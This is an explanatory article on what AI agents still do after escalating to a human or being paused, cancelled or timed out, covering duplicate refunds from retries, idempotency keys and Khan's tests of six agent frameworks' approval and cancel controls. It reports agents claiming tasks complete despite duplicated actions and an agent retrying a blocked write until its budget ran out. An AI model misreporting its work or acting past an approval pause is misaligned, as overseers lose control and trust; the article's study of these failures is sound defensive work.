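# Residual actions after escalation: what AI agents still do once a problem has been handed to a human

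## What can an AI agent still do after it has handed a problem to a human?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and connects to tools, so that the model's output can change things outside the conversation. A language model on its own only writes text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the harness, the program that turns this text into action. The harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions specified in it, returns the results to the model, and repeats this cycle until the work is done. Each cycle is a step, and all the steps spent on one task make up a run. Companies use agents to answer customers and repair software, and often give them a way to pass a problem to a person.

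A residual action is any effect that an agent's run has on the outside world after the agent has handed a problem to a human, or after someone has stopped the run, and before a human has decided what to do. Such effects are possible because an agent acts through several pieces of software, most of which can keep working without further output from the model.

A model requests an action by making a tool call. To refund a customer, for example, it writes the name of the refund tool, the order number and the amount. The harness checks the call against its rules and sends a corresponding request over the network to a payment service, which processes it on its own schedule. Joshi treats the model's reply as a request that the harness grants or refuses under its permission rules.

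In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tests how six agent frameworks (ready-made software for building and running agents) pause and cancel runs. Khan counts an action as taken once it reaches its commit point, the moment after which the tool can no longer withdraw it by itself. A payment reaches that point when a request captures the money, and an e-mail when the sender hands it off for delivery. Calculating a refund or submitting it for approval does not count. A person may be able to repair a completed refund later, for instance by charging the customer again, but the refund has still taken place.

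### What escalation does

Escalation means handing a decision or task to a human, which the model usually does with one more tool call. Twilio's *Escalate to a human agent*, a guide for developers of customer-service agents, shows how to give the model a handoff tool and instructions on when to use it, for example when the customer asks for a person or the conversation turns to a billing dispute. In a text chat, the tool posts the details of the conversation to a routing service, which starts a new process for that customer. On a phone call, the tool only stores the details at first, and the handoff happens after the caller hears one last reply from the model. ElevenLabs' *Transfer to human* describes a similar tool that transfers a call to a telephone number.

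*The Escalation Path That Routes Back to the Agent*, an essay on tianpan.co, points out that a ticketing tool returns "ticket created" to the model whether a person reads the ticket the next day, another program reads it within seconds, or nobody reads it. The essay's main case, in which other agents answered every escalation that an audit sampled, is an anecdote about an unnamed company. The point holds without the anecdote, because the sender of a message to a queue learns only that the queue has accepted it.

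Whether an agent can continue after escalating depends on how the developer built the harness, even when the escalation tools have the same name. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a tool called escalate_to_human that ends the run and files a ticket. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, an experiment on agents whose requests time out or fail, Li (2026) used a tool with the same name that contacts a simulated operator. The operator answers after 15 simulated minutes or, in one version of the experiment, never. In either case, the run continues until the agent closes it with a separate tool. The proposed *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) lets an agent attach a default answer to its question. If no human replies within a set time, the default applies and the agent finishes the task. Anything the agent does as a result of that default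 is also a residual action, since no human made the decision.

### Escalation, approval pause, timeout and cancellation

Escalation is one of four events that can lead an operator to believe that an agent has stopped. In an escalation, the model sends a message to a person. Sending the message doesn't block any other action unless the harness treats the call as the end of the run.

An approval pause holds a particular tool call before it runs. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a run that records an interruption instead of executing the tool, then returns it with a saved copy of the run's state. The developer's application approves or rejects the call, and the same run continues from the saved state, perhaps much later. LangChain, the company behind the LangGraph framework, documents a pause that waits indefinitely. A pause is for an action that should not have happened yet,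 whereas an agent often escalates because an action has already gone wrong. Khan notes that an operator who requires approval for refunds expects no refund until they agree, but in all five tested frameworks that offer such a pause, another call from the same step could take effect during the wait.

A timeout occurs when a sender receives no answer within its time limit. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, the sender should then cancel the request and stop waiting. The timeout doesn't show whether the action was carried out. Li distinguishes three situations that look identical to the agent at that moment: the service never carried out the request, it carried out the request but the reply got lost, or the request is still on its way.

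Cancellation is an order from a person or another program to end a request or a whole run. In the Model Context Protocol, it is an optional notification that a request should end. *Airlock* (2026), which compares the controls of several frameworks and protocols, quotes the standard's wording that the receiver "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The comparison also lists LangGraph's cancellation as stopping the process that executes the run, though a tool call may already have started.

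Khan lists four conditions that an operator can reasonably expect these controls to meet. No action that needs approval should take effect between the pause and the decision, and a rejected action should never take effect. When a run resumes, each action should happen at most once. After the caller has seen a cancellation or a timeout, the run should have no further effects. None of the six frameworks met all of these conditions in Khan's tests. The list does not include escalation, which makes sense because a tool that files a ticket is only meant to deliver a message. An operator who expects it to stop the agent is relying on a guarantee that the software does not provide.

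### A refund at 17:58

Suppose a customer has bought five chairs at $120 each, and one arrives broken. At 17:58 an AI support agent requests a $120 refund and, in the same step, an e-mail to the customer confirming the refund. The harness sends the refund request to the payment service and puts the e-mail in a queue. After thirty seconds without a response from the payment service, the harness reports a timeout to the model. The model calls the escalation tool, receives "ticket created" and tells the customer that a colleague will be in touch. The support team has gone home, so no human opens the ticket until 09:00.

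The example uses a partial refund because a full refund would normally leave nothing to return, so repeating the request would do no harm. Li's simulated billing service likewise treats a repeated refund as harmless. In the example, the payment service also cannot recognise repeated requests. The times below are invented, and all six events would rarely happen in one night.

| Time | What happens | Source of the residual action | Immediate cause |
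|---|---|---|---|
| 17:59 | The code that connects the harness to the payment service resends the refund | Automatic retry | Harness |
| 18:00 | The confirmation e-mail leaves the queue | Queued call | Harness |
| 18:02 | The customer asks for news, and the model requests the refund again | New attempt by the model | Model |
| 18:07 | The original refund request goes through | In-flight call | Payment service |
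| 02:00 | A nightly job finds the refund listed as "pending" and submits it | Scheduled work | Outside system |
| 03:00 | A server restarts, and the harness recovers the unfinished run by repeating the step with the refund in it | Replay | Harness |

If everything in the table happens, the customer receives five refunds, totaling the full $600, and an e-mail confirming one of them. The ticket, written at 17:58, records only one refund, which timed out. Tickets can also be incomplete about what happened before the handoff. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a language model graded the agents' tickets and rated almost all of them as naming the obstacle, but 35.7% as only partly describing what the agent had done and checked.

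### The six sources

The refund at 18:07 comes from an in-flight call, which the harness has sent but has not yet received a result for. The model requested the call, but after 17:58 the outcome depends on the network and the payment service. Services differ in how long such a request can remain pending, and Li says few document a limit. In the part of Li's simulation that varied the delay, late requests took effect between 40 seconds and two hours after the agent sent them, with a median of about nine minutes. Li chose that distribution for the simulation, so it isn't evidence of how long real payment services take.

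Queued calls are requests that the model has made but the harness has not yet sent. The model requested the confirmation e-mail before the timeout, when a confirmation still made sense, and the harness will send it unless a developer has programmed the harness to empty the queue on escalation. Sibling calls, which the model issues in the same step as a call that is waiting for approval, are similar. If the refund had needed approval, the e-mail could have gone out while the refund waited. The harness causes both kinds of effect because it controls when the model's requests are sent.

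Automatic retries come from software underneath the model. A harness usually connects to a service through a client library, a package of ready-made code, and many such libraries resend a request after a timeout or a server error. Li imitates common defaults with up to three resends and growing waits between them. The model can't see the resends or the waits. In the example, the library's retry schedule runs longer than the harness's thirty-second limit, so the resend comes after the model has already escalated. Systems outside the harness can also deliver one request twice without producing an error anywhere.

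Replay happens when a paused or crashed run resumes and the harness runs earlier steps again. LangChain tells developers that a node, the unit of work in a LangGraph program, restarts from its beginning after a pause, so any code before the pause runs a second time. It advises them to put actions with outside effects after the pause or make them safe to repeat. The harness causes the replay, regardless of what the model would have chosen. An overnight restart can trigger it, and so can a person who presses "resume" thinking that this only approves one refund.

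A new attempt comes from the model itself, but it can happen only if the harness still passes messages to the model. In the example, the chat stays open, so the model can try again when the customer asks a question at 18:02. Models do repeat actions that have already failed. Chen and colleagues describe a coding agent that could not write to a protected folder. Within five steps it had enough evidence that only a person could help, but it kept retrying the write until it had used up its budget. That agent had not escalated. If the escalation tool ends the run, as it does in their experiment, the model cannot make new attempts after the handoff.

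Delegated and scheduled work can continue after the run that set it up has ended. Joshi calls a second agent started by the first a "helper", and notes that schedules and other agents can begin a new round of work while no person is watching. If the support agent had asked a helper to settle the refund, the helper would carry on with its own model and tool calls. The nightly job in the table is an ordinary program in another department that submits every pending refund, without using a model or having any connection to the ticket.

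Stopping the model therefore affects only some of the six. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* warns that an instruction to stop is of little use if the agent can still use its tools. The refund example is a harder case, in which the model obeys completely. Suppose an operator notices the escalation within seconds and cuts off all access to the model. This prevents the attempt at 18:02 and any new step by a helper that depends on the same model. The other events in the table can all still occur, and the customer can still receive four refunds, totaling $480.

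Shutting down the harness as well would prevent the library's resend and the e-mail, if both run inside the harness, and would delay the replay until somebody restarts it. Two refunds ($240) would remain because shutting down the harness can't stop the original request or the nightly job. A clean stop inside the harness is also harder to build than it sounds. Joshi built a desktop harness and assessed it on an item requiring that no new tool or request start after a stop, along with related conditions. The harness failed the item. This was a self-assessment of one program, with no second rater.

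## Why can a retry carry out the same action twice?

A retry repeats a request that seems to have failed. If the first request took effect after all, the retry carries out the action a second time. In the refund example, this can happen in four steps:

1. The harness sends the refund request, and the payment service receives it.
2. The service pays $120 back to the customer.
3. The service sends a confirmation, but the connection drops, or the confirmation arrives after the caller has stopped waiting.
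4. The caller registers a timeout and sends the request again. Unless the service can recognise the repeat, it pays another $120.

Resending a request is the right decision if the first one never arrived, but the caller can't tell whether it did. An error or timeout that leaves this uncertain is called an ambiguous failure. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem back to early work on remote procedure calls, which let a program on one computer run a function on another.

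Error messages can mislead in the same way as timeouts. Li's simulation includes services that carry out a request and then return HTTP 500, the general code for a server error. The six strongest models repeated the action in 8% of these runs, compared with 0.5% when a timeout hid a completed action.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes four types of failure that can mislead an agent. In a timeout after dispatch, the service has started or finished the action, but its reply doesn't arrive in time. In delayed visibility, the action has succeeded but a check still shows the old state, for instance because it reads a copy of the data that hasn't been updated yet. In partial success, the service carries out only part of a compound action and may still report success. For instance, an invoice might exist without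 its amount. In a stale conflict, the service rejects the action because another program has changed the data since the agent last read it.

Resending a request after a timeout or a misleading check can duplicate a finished action, and resending it after a partial success can repeat the part that worked. Retrying a request that was rejected because its data was out of date is less dangerous because the action hasn't happened, but the same request may keep failing until the agent reads the current data.

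### How layers of retries multiply

*Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, explains that many failures are brief or affect only some requests, so a second attempt often succeeds. Developers therefore add retries at several levels of a system, often without knowing about the retries at other levels. One setting in the Amazon Web Services guide *Configure retry behavior in the Amazon SDK for Java 2.x* allows a client library two retries, or three attempts in total.

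Suppose the refund passes through three layers, each of which makes up to three attempts. The model requests the refund, a queue worker (a program that runs jobs from a queue) picks up the request, and a client library sends it to the payment service. The worker can run the job three times, and the library can send three requests per run, so one tool call can produce nine requests. If the model makes three tool calls in total and each returns an error, the payment service can receive 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests, although the model has seen only three errors.

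The system reaches this upper limit only if every attempt fails or appears to fail. The Amazon Builders' Library article gives a larger example, in which three tries at each of five layers multiply the load on a database by 243. That example is mainly about overload, but with refunds, each extra request could also issue another payment. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* advises developers to retry at one level only and lists retrying actions that are unsafe to repeat as a common mistake.

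When Li added one hidden layer of automatic retries underneath four models, the share of runs in which every required action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The retries turned each lost reply into a duplicate action before any error reached the model. So even if a model escalates at the first error it receives, the action may already have happened twice.

### Checking before retrying

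An agent can avoid some duplicates by looking up the result of an action before repeating it. Mansoor and colleagues built this into a wrapper, a layer of code around each tool. Their procedure, verify-before-retry, works as follows:

1. The wrapper executes the action with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise repeats of the same request.
2. If the response is a clear success or a clear failure, the wrapper reports it to the model.
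3. If the response is ambiguous, the wrapper waits and then runs a verifier, which reads the current data without changing anything.
4. If the intended result exists, the wrapper reports success. If the result is missing, the wrapper executes the action again with the same key. If the check is inconclusive, the wrapper tries another round, provided it has any left.
5. When it runs out of rounds, the wrapper reports failure.

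The verifier has to check the whole result. For an invoice, it compares the invoice number and the amount, because a half-finished row would pass a test that only checked whether a row existed. Developers have to write a check like this for every kind of action.

The printed algorithm also ends after the last retry without reading the response. With the experiment's limit of one retry, it would report failure even if the retry had worked, and the model might then request the action again. The experiment's code may differ from the printed version.

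### What the experiment measured

Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in 300 simulated runs with two tasks. In the customer task, an agent had to create a customer record, set it to active and send exactly one welcome message. In the invoice task, it had to update a row, create a matching record and mark the new record as recorded. A simulator injected the four failure types at three levels. The probability of a timeout after dispatch was 5% at the low level and 35% at the high level. At the high level, the probabilities of the other failures were 25% for delayed visibility, 15% for partial success and 10% for conflicts.

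One agent used the wrapper, while the baseline agent retried directly after an error. Each combination of task, fault level and agent ran 25 times, and both agents faced the same sequence of faults. The table shows the percentage of runs with a duplicate action and the percentage that ended in the correct state.

| Task | Fault level | Duplicates, baseline | Duplicates, wrapper | Success, baseline | Success, wrapper |
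|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer | High | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

At the high fault level, duplicates fell from 72% to 20% in the customer task and from 76% to 20% in the invoice task. The paper claims a significant reduction in every setting, but the p-values for the customer task at low and medium faults are 0.0502 and 0.0622, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The remaining duplicates could come from outdated reads, since the paper acknowledges the wrapper can fail when the verifier sees old data.

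A test that checks only the final result can easily miss duplicate actions. In the invoice task at the high fault level, 24 of the baseline's 25 runs ended with a correct invoice, but 19 contained a duplicate action. At least 18 runs therefore had both, and would have passed a check of the final invoice alone. The agents' own reports are no more reliable, since agents in Li's main experiment reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action.

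Mansoor and colleagues also ran an ablation, which removes parts of a system to find out which ones matter. It covered only the customer task at the medium fault level. The baseline produced duplicates in about 42% of runs and succeeded in about 58%. An agent that checked after an ambiguous failure but never retried produced duplicates in about 20% and succeeded in about 80%. The full procedure of checking and then retrying produced duplicates in about 28% and succeeded in about 72%. Most of the improvement therefore came from checking, and each retry seems to have created another chance of a duplicate.

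The difference between 20% and 28% may be due to chance, because the paper doesn't state how many runs the ablation included. The ablation also used a different configuration, so its rates aren't comparable with those in the table. If the result holds up, it is a reason for agents to check once and then escalate an unresolved failure without another attempt.

The study is also limited to a simulator, two short workflows and one small model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. The baseline had instructions to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys, so its 72% doesn't show how often an agent would duplicate actions if left to its own judgement. The main comparison changed the checks and the keys together, so it can't show how much the keys contributed.

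Li later tested a version of verify-before-retry on four models without telling them to retry blindly. The duplicate rate stayed the same or rose by one or two percentage points for the three stronger models, because they already checked before retrying. It fell from 40% to 35% for the weakest model. Li's tasks asked for every action to happen exactly once, which made the models more careful. Without that instruction, duplicates after failures that a check could resolve rose from 12% to 22% in a comparison of six models.

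### When checking fails

Checking for the result of the first request before retrying helps only if that result is already visible. The six strongest models Li tested almost never duplicated an action after a lost reply, but they duplicated one in 56% of runs in which the first request was still pending. They looked for the result, found nothing and sent the request again, and then the original request also went through.

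Li proves that better models could not solve this by checking alone. Suppose a request times out at a service that can't recognise repeats. The request might never take effect, or it might take effect after a long delay, and every check returns the same answer either way until the delay is over. An agent that always completes the task when the request never takes effect must resend it at some point, say within ten minutes. If the request is instead delayed by an hour, the agent will still resend it within ten minutes, and the action will happen twice.

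If the service has a known maximum delay, the agent solves the problem by waiting that long, plus the time a result needs to become visible, and then checking. When every late request in Li's simulation took 90 seconds, the action ran exactly once in 99% of runs with a two-minute wait. When delays ranged up to two hours, this fell to 84% with a one-hour wait, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes.

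Being able to check can even make duplicates more common. After failures that hid a completed or late action, the strongest models in Li's study duplicated 13% of the actions they could not look up, compared with 28% to 31% of comparable actions they could look up. Without a lookup, they usually escalated to a simulated operator who always knew what had happened, though a real support team might not.

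*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gives a general rule that a retry is justified only if there is proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and can't take effect later, or if the service guarantees that a repeat will have no further effect. A lookup that returns "not found" is usually not such proof. A retry that meets neither condition is unjustified under this rule, even if it turns out well by luck.

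### At least once and exactly once

Engineers distinguish three guarantees about how often an action happens. If a caller sends a request and never repeats it, the action happens "at most once" and may not happen at all. Repeating the request until the caller receives a confirmation guarantees "at least once", but the action may happen several times. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* describes both as relatively simple. A refund needs "exactly once", which usually requires a caller that keeps trying and a receiver that performs the action only once, even if the request arrives several times.

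An action is idempotent if repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a customer's status to "active" is naturally idempotent, but sending a welcome message isn't. For actions that aren't idempotent, the caller can attach an idempotency key. Stripe, a payment company, saves the first response under the key and returns it whenever the key is reused, even if that response was an error. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the service also returns an error if the details of the two requests differ. Keys can expire after 24 hours, so if a human takes longer than that to decide, a retry may repeat the action.

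Unlike a check, a key also prevents duplicates when the original request is still in transit. If the service processes the retry first, the original arrives with a key that has already been used, so it has no further effect. In Li's experiment, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a late request led to a duplicate. Offering keys for every action, with no other change, lowered the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

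The first request must carry the key, and any retry must reuse it unchanged. In Li's experiment, 56 retries followed a first attempt that had no key, and 68% of them ended in a duplicate because the service could not connect the two requests. In two further cases the model made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates.

Liu and colleagues found that a label alone can make a model choose the wrong key. They gave models the correct key after a timeout, explained the service's rules and, in some prompts, showed a second key that offered no protection. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna used the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the second key an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "candidate recovery key". Two other OpenAI models chose correctly every time. The experiment covered only four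 synthetic tasks with one decision each, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. It supports Li's advice that the harness should assign one key to each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies.

### How to build the key

Mansoor and colleagues calculate their key from four pieces of information:

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

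A hash function turns its inputs into a short string. The same inputs always produce the same string, and changing any of them almost certainly produces a different one. The payload contains the details of the request, such as the order number and the amount. The timestamp bucket is the period in which the call is made. Including it presumably lets an agent make an identical payment later, but the paper doesn't give a reason for the bucket or say how long it is.

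With one-hour buckets, a call at 16:59 and its retry at 17:01 fall in different periods, so they get different keys and the service pays twice. The buckets can also block a legitimate refund. If two of the customer's chairs arrive broken, and the agent requests a $120 refund for one at 16:10 and another $120 for the other at 16:40, both requests have the same key. The service returns the saved confirmation of the first refund and never pays the second, and nobody sees an error.

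Changing the bucket length makes one of these errors less likely and the other more likely. If calls occur at random times, a retry after a delay *d* falls into a new bucket of length *B* with probability *d*/*B*, as long as *d* is shorter than *B*. For a two-minute delay, the probability is 1 in 30 with one-hour buckets and 1 in 720 with one-day buckets. Two genuine payments separated by a time *g* get the same key with probability 1 − *g*/*B*. For payments 30 minutes apart, the probability is 50% with one-hour buckets and 98% with one-day buckets.

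Retries inside the wrapper avoid the boundary problem because the wrapper uses the same key for each attempt. The problem arises when something outside the wrapper repeats the action and the wrapper calculates a new key. This can happen when the model makes a new tool call, a queue worker reruns the whole job, or a replay starts after a restart. The key's other inputs can change too. A model may reword the note attached to a refund, which alters the payload, and a second agent that takes over the case has a different agent ID.

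Two requests with identical contents are not necessarily duplicates. A customer who sends Amazon two identical requests for a virtual server may want two servers, so Amazon prefers the caller to supply an identifier that makes the intention clear, according to a passage reproduced in annotations on Hypothesis, a service for commenting on web pages.

The workflow step can provide this identifier. For the broken chair, the key could combine the return number with the word "refund". It would be the same at 16:59, at 17:01 and the next morning, whichever program sent the request. A second broken chair would have its own return number and so its own key. In Zhu and colleagues' model of recovery, each operation likewise keeps its key through all attempts, and different operations have different keys.

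The table compares both methods with a random key, which Stripe suggests as one option. The comparison assumes the software creates a new key for every tool call and doesn't store it for later calls.

| Situation | Random key per tool call | Hash with one-hour bucket | Key from the workflow step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client library resends within one tool call | One refund | One refund | One refund |
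| The model requests the refund at 16:59 and again at 17:01 | Two refunds | Two refunds | One refund |
| Two chairs need $120 refunds at 16:10 and 16:40 | Both paid | Second refund missing | Both paid |
| The model rewords the note in a second tool call | Two refunds | Two refunds | One refund, and an error if the service compares details |

How many of the 27 requests in the earlier example the service can recognise as repeats also depends on which layer creates the key. If the client library creates a new key each time the worker calls it, the requests carry nine different keys and can still cause nine refunds. If the worker creates one key per job, they can still cause three. The total is limited to one only if all 27 requests carry the same key, created once for the intended refund.

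Step keys are easy to add to a fixed workflow, where a developer has defined the steps in advance. An agent that chooses its own next action has no predefined steps, so when it requests a second $120 refund, the harness has to determine whether the request is a repeat or a new refund. It can use a return number to tell them apart if the company issues one for each broken chair and the tool requires it.

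Suppose the payment service in the overnight example accepted keys and kept them until morning. If the software calculated an hourly key for every request, the customer would still receive four of the five refunds ($480), because only the original request at 17:58 and the resend at 17:59 fall in the same hour. With a step key, all the requests from the agent's harness would produce only one refund. The nightly job would add another, for a total of $240, unless the first system had saved the key with the pending refund and the job included it in its request.

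## What happens to parallel and running tool calls when a framework pauses, resumes, cancels or times out?

An idempotency key prevents a duplicate refund, but it can't stop the first refund from going out while a human is still deciding whether to allow it. Whether that happens depends on the framework, which controls when tool calls start and whether they can finish after someone intervenes. Most frameworks let developers pause a run for approval, resume it, cancel it or set a time limit. Khan tested these controls in July 2026 and found that each can fail, though not in every framework.

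### What the controls should guarantee

Khan judges the controls by the four conditions listed earlier: no action that needs approval takes effect during the pause, rejected actions never take effect, a resumed run repeats nothing, and nothing happens after a reported cancellation or timeout. Each condition can be checked at the commit point using an event log. The conditions only rule out unwanted actions, so a framework that held every refund indefinitely would satisfy them.

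No vendor promises to meet all of these conditions. Khan derives them from the names of the controls and the documentation. LangChain's *Interrupts*, for example, describes a way to "pause graph execution at specific points", and OpenAI tells developers that "the run pauses until you approve or reject it". Khan calls the failures a mismatch between what operators have reason to expect and what the software does, and leaves the maintainers to decide which are bugs.

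### How the tests work

Khan wrote minimal programs, called probes, that each contain one control. Ordinary functions replace the model and the tools, so the outcome doesn't depend on a model's output. Each action adds a line to a log at its commit point. Khan decided in advance which log pattern would count as a failure, so each probe either passes or fails. The results were the same in at least three separate computing environments.

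The six frameworks differ in how they run several calls at once. LangGraph runs a program as a graph, and all the nodes that are ready run together in one step. LangGraph.js uses the same design in JavaScript. LlamaIndex Workflows passes events between steps, while Microsoft Agent Framework passes messages between components. The OpenAI Agents SDK runs the tool calls from one model reply in parallel. CrewAI assigns tasks to agents with different roles.

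The table shows whether each failure occurred. An async tool is written so that the framework can interrupt it while it waits. A worker thread is a separate line of execution for code that can't be interrupted this way.

| Framework and version | Another action runs during the pause | Resuming repeats an action | Cancelled tool on a worker thread still acts | Cancelled async tool still acts | Action lands after a reported timeout |
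|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Not applicable | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Yes | No result | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No approval pause | No result | Yes | No result | No, but it reports the timeout late |

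Tests of this kind can prove that a failure exists and locate its cause, but they can't show how often it happens in real use.

### A sibling call runs while its neighbour waits

Suppose the $120 refund for the broken chair needs approval, but the e-mail confirming it does not:

1. The model requests the refund and the e-mail in the same step.
2. The framework holds the refund.
3. The framework runs the e-mail tool, and the e-mail goes out.
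4. The framework reports that the run has paused.
5. The operator rejects the refund, but the customer already has an e-mail confirming it.

The five frameworks that can pause for approval before an action all failed this test. CrewAI's built-in human review comes after a tool has run, so there was no pause to test.

Rejecting the request quickly doesn't stop the second action, because in every failing probe that action finished within the step that raised the pause, before any program could show the request to a person. Khan also varied the length of the pause in LangGraph from zero to two seconds, with 20 runs at each of five lengths, and the action took effect during the pause in all 100 runs. In a separate demonstration, the action was a real web request, which reached a local server 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

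To find out whether the failure depended on the design of the probe, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows. Each had three to eight nodes, including one approval request and one to three actions. The remaining nodes only read data. The position of an action relative to the approval request completely determined the result:

| Position of the action | Took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
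| Parallel branch, same step as the approval request | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel branch, later step | 0 of 331 |
| After the approval request on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

LangGraph finishes the current step and starts no new one until the run resumes, which explains the zeros. For parallel branches, the zero applies only during the pause. After the run resumes, an action on such a branch can still go ahead despite a rejection, unless the developer has made it depend on the human's answer.

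Khan argues that the problem follows from two design choices, running branches in parallel and having an approval request hold only its own branch. A framework with this design can make every other action wait for the decision, which gives up some of the parallelism. It can let the other actions run, as the tested frameworks do. Or it can check each action against the state of the pause just before the action takes effect, as Khan's repair does with a gate outside the framework.

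One could reasonably object to calling this a failure, because in Khan's probe, as in the example, the action that goes ahead has no approval requirement of its own. In the example, the refund waited, and nobody told the framework to hold the e-mail. Developers set the requirement separately for each tool, according to OpenAI's *human in the loop*, a guide to the JavaScript version of its SDK. The first of the four conditions also covers only actions that need approval, so whether the framework broke it depends on what the operator thinks the pause covers. Someone who reads "the run pauses" will probably assume that the e-mail waits too.

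Developers can reduce the risk by requiring approval for both tools. In a LangChain example, two parallel branches each stop with a separate question, and a person answers both at once. Requiring approval works only if the developer has identified every tool whose effects should wait.

### Resuming a run repeats an earlier action

Because LangGraph restarts a paused node from its beginning, in both Python and JavaScript, an action placed before the approval request in the same node happens again:

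1. A node credits the customer's account with $10 as an apology, then asks for approval of the refund.
2. The framework saves the state of the run and waits.
3. The operator approves the refund.
4. The framework restarts the node, which credits another $10 before it continues with the refund.

Rejecting the refund would also produce the second credit, because the framework has to resume the run to process either answer.

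LangChain warns developers that resuming a paused run can repeat earlier tool calls, but the problem is easy to overlook. In one of LangChain's examples, a node runs the tool calls in a model's reply one after another, and an e-mail tool pauses for approval. The example is safe because e-mail is its only tool. If a developer added a refund tool that didn't ask for approval, and the model requested a refund followed by an e-mail, the node would issue the refund before the pause and again when the run resumed.

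Loops make the repetition worse. Suppose a node sends the customer a reminder, pauses for an answer, and repeats both steps until the answer is valid. Each time the run resumes, the node replays every earlier round. If the fourth answer is the first valid one, the customer receives 14 reminders instead of four. LangChain advises developers to pause only once per node and to run the node again if the answer is invalid.

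In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a question on LangChain's forum, a developer describes work that should run exactly once so that a human can check it. To keep the work from running again on resume, the team would have to split each of its nodes in two, with the work in one and the pause in the next. The developer found an internal setting that shows whether a run is resuming, but it also turns on during automatic retries.

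Splitting the node prevents the repetition. In Khan's 1,000 random workflows, the node with the approval request ran again every time, but no completed action happened twice, because each action had its own node. However, if the new node runs in parallel with the approval request, its action takes effect during the pause. An action that should wait for the human therefore belongs in a node after the request.

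The LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks passed the replay test because they keep completed work when a run resumes. Microsoft's and OpenAI's store finished results with the saved run, and LlamaIndex restores the progress of each step. Microsoft's framework also passed when a new process loaded the saved run. Khan couldn't test CrewAI because it couldn't save the state of a crew with tools.

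A badly timed crash can also make a framework repeat work it had already finished. In a LangGraph bug report, Khan showed that the framework could save a finished task's results before or after the next checkpoint, even in a mode meant to save them reliably. After a crash at the same point, one machine repeated the task's outside effects and another did not. Several other developers reproduced the duplicates.

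### A cancelled call finishes on a worker thread

Cancelling a run can end the framework's wait for a tool without ending the tool itself:

1. The framework starts the refund tool on a worker thread.
2. The operator cancels the run.
3. The framework stops waiting for the thread and reports that it has cancelled the run.
4. The thread keeps running and issues the refund.

All five Python frameworks failed this test. LlamaIndex's own cancel function raised an error inside the workflow but didn't reach the thread. LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK stopped the same action when it was an async tool, because an async tool regularly hands control back while it waits and the framework can end it at one of those points.

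In LangGraph.js, even the async version took effect after the cancellation, because JavaScript cannot interrupt this kind of code from outside. The same cancel button can therefore work for one tool and fail for another, depending on the tool's language and how the developer wrote it, and the operator sees no difference. Joshi notes that a harness that checks for a stop only once per step can let another tool start.

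Passing this test is a limited guarantee. The actions in Khan's test wrote to a log on the same machine, so stopping the function before its commit point prevented the effect. But if an async refund tool has already sent its request to a payment service, ending the tool doesn't withdraw the request.

### A call completes after its timeout

A time limit fails in much the same way. The framework, or the program that started it, stops waiting after thirty seconds and reports a timeout, but the tool still issues the refund a moment later. This happened in LangGraph, LangGraph.js and Microsoft Agent Framework. The tested versions of LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no time limit for a whole run, so Khan added one with the programming language's own functions. The failures in those two frameworks therefore show the effect of a common workaround and are weaker evidence against the frameworks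 themselves.

LlamaIndex passed. The OpenAI Agents SDK stopped async tools at the deadline and raised an error if a developer set a time limit on a tool it couldn't interrupt. Seeing that error while building the agent is much better than discovering a refund that was issued after the deadline.

CrewAI waited for the action to finish before reporting that it had timed out. Nothing happened after the report, so CrewAI technically met the fourth condition. But the caller waited past the deadline and then received a timeout message for a completed action. A caller that assumes the action failed and retries it will duplicate the action.

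Khan considers actions during an approval pause the most serious of these failures, because the pause is meant to prevent them. The harm from replay depends on whether the action is safe to repeat. A late cancellation or timeout usually involves a single action that was already running.

### How often do models trigger the approval failure?

An action can bypass an approval pause only if the run contains parallel calls. If the model chooses the calls, it has to request several in one reply. Khan measured how often models request a consequential tool together with a harmless one, using ten tasks written for the study. Each task offered one consequential tool, such as issuing a refund, and two harmless tools that only read data. The models ran each task 100 times. Khan counted only the requests, and the consequential tool never actually ran.

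A second experiment connected live models to a LangGraph workflow with an approval pause. It used three of the tasks that had triggered the pattern, with 100 runs per task and model.

| Model | Combined calls, ten tasks | Action took effect during the pause, three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 133 of 300 (44%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 56 of 300 (19%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 26 of 300 (9%) |
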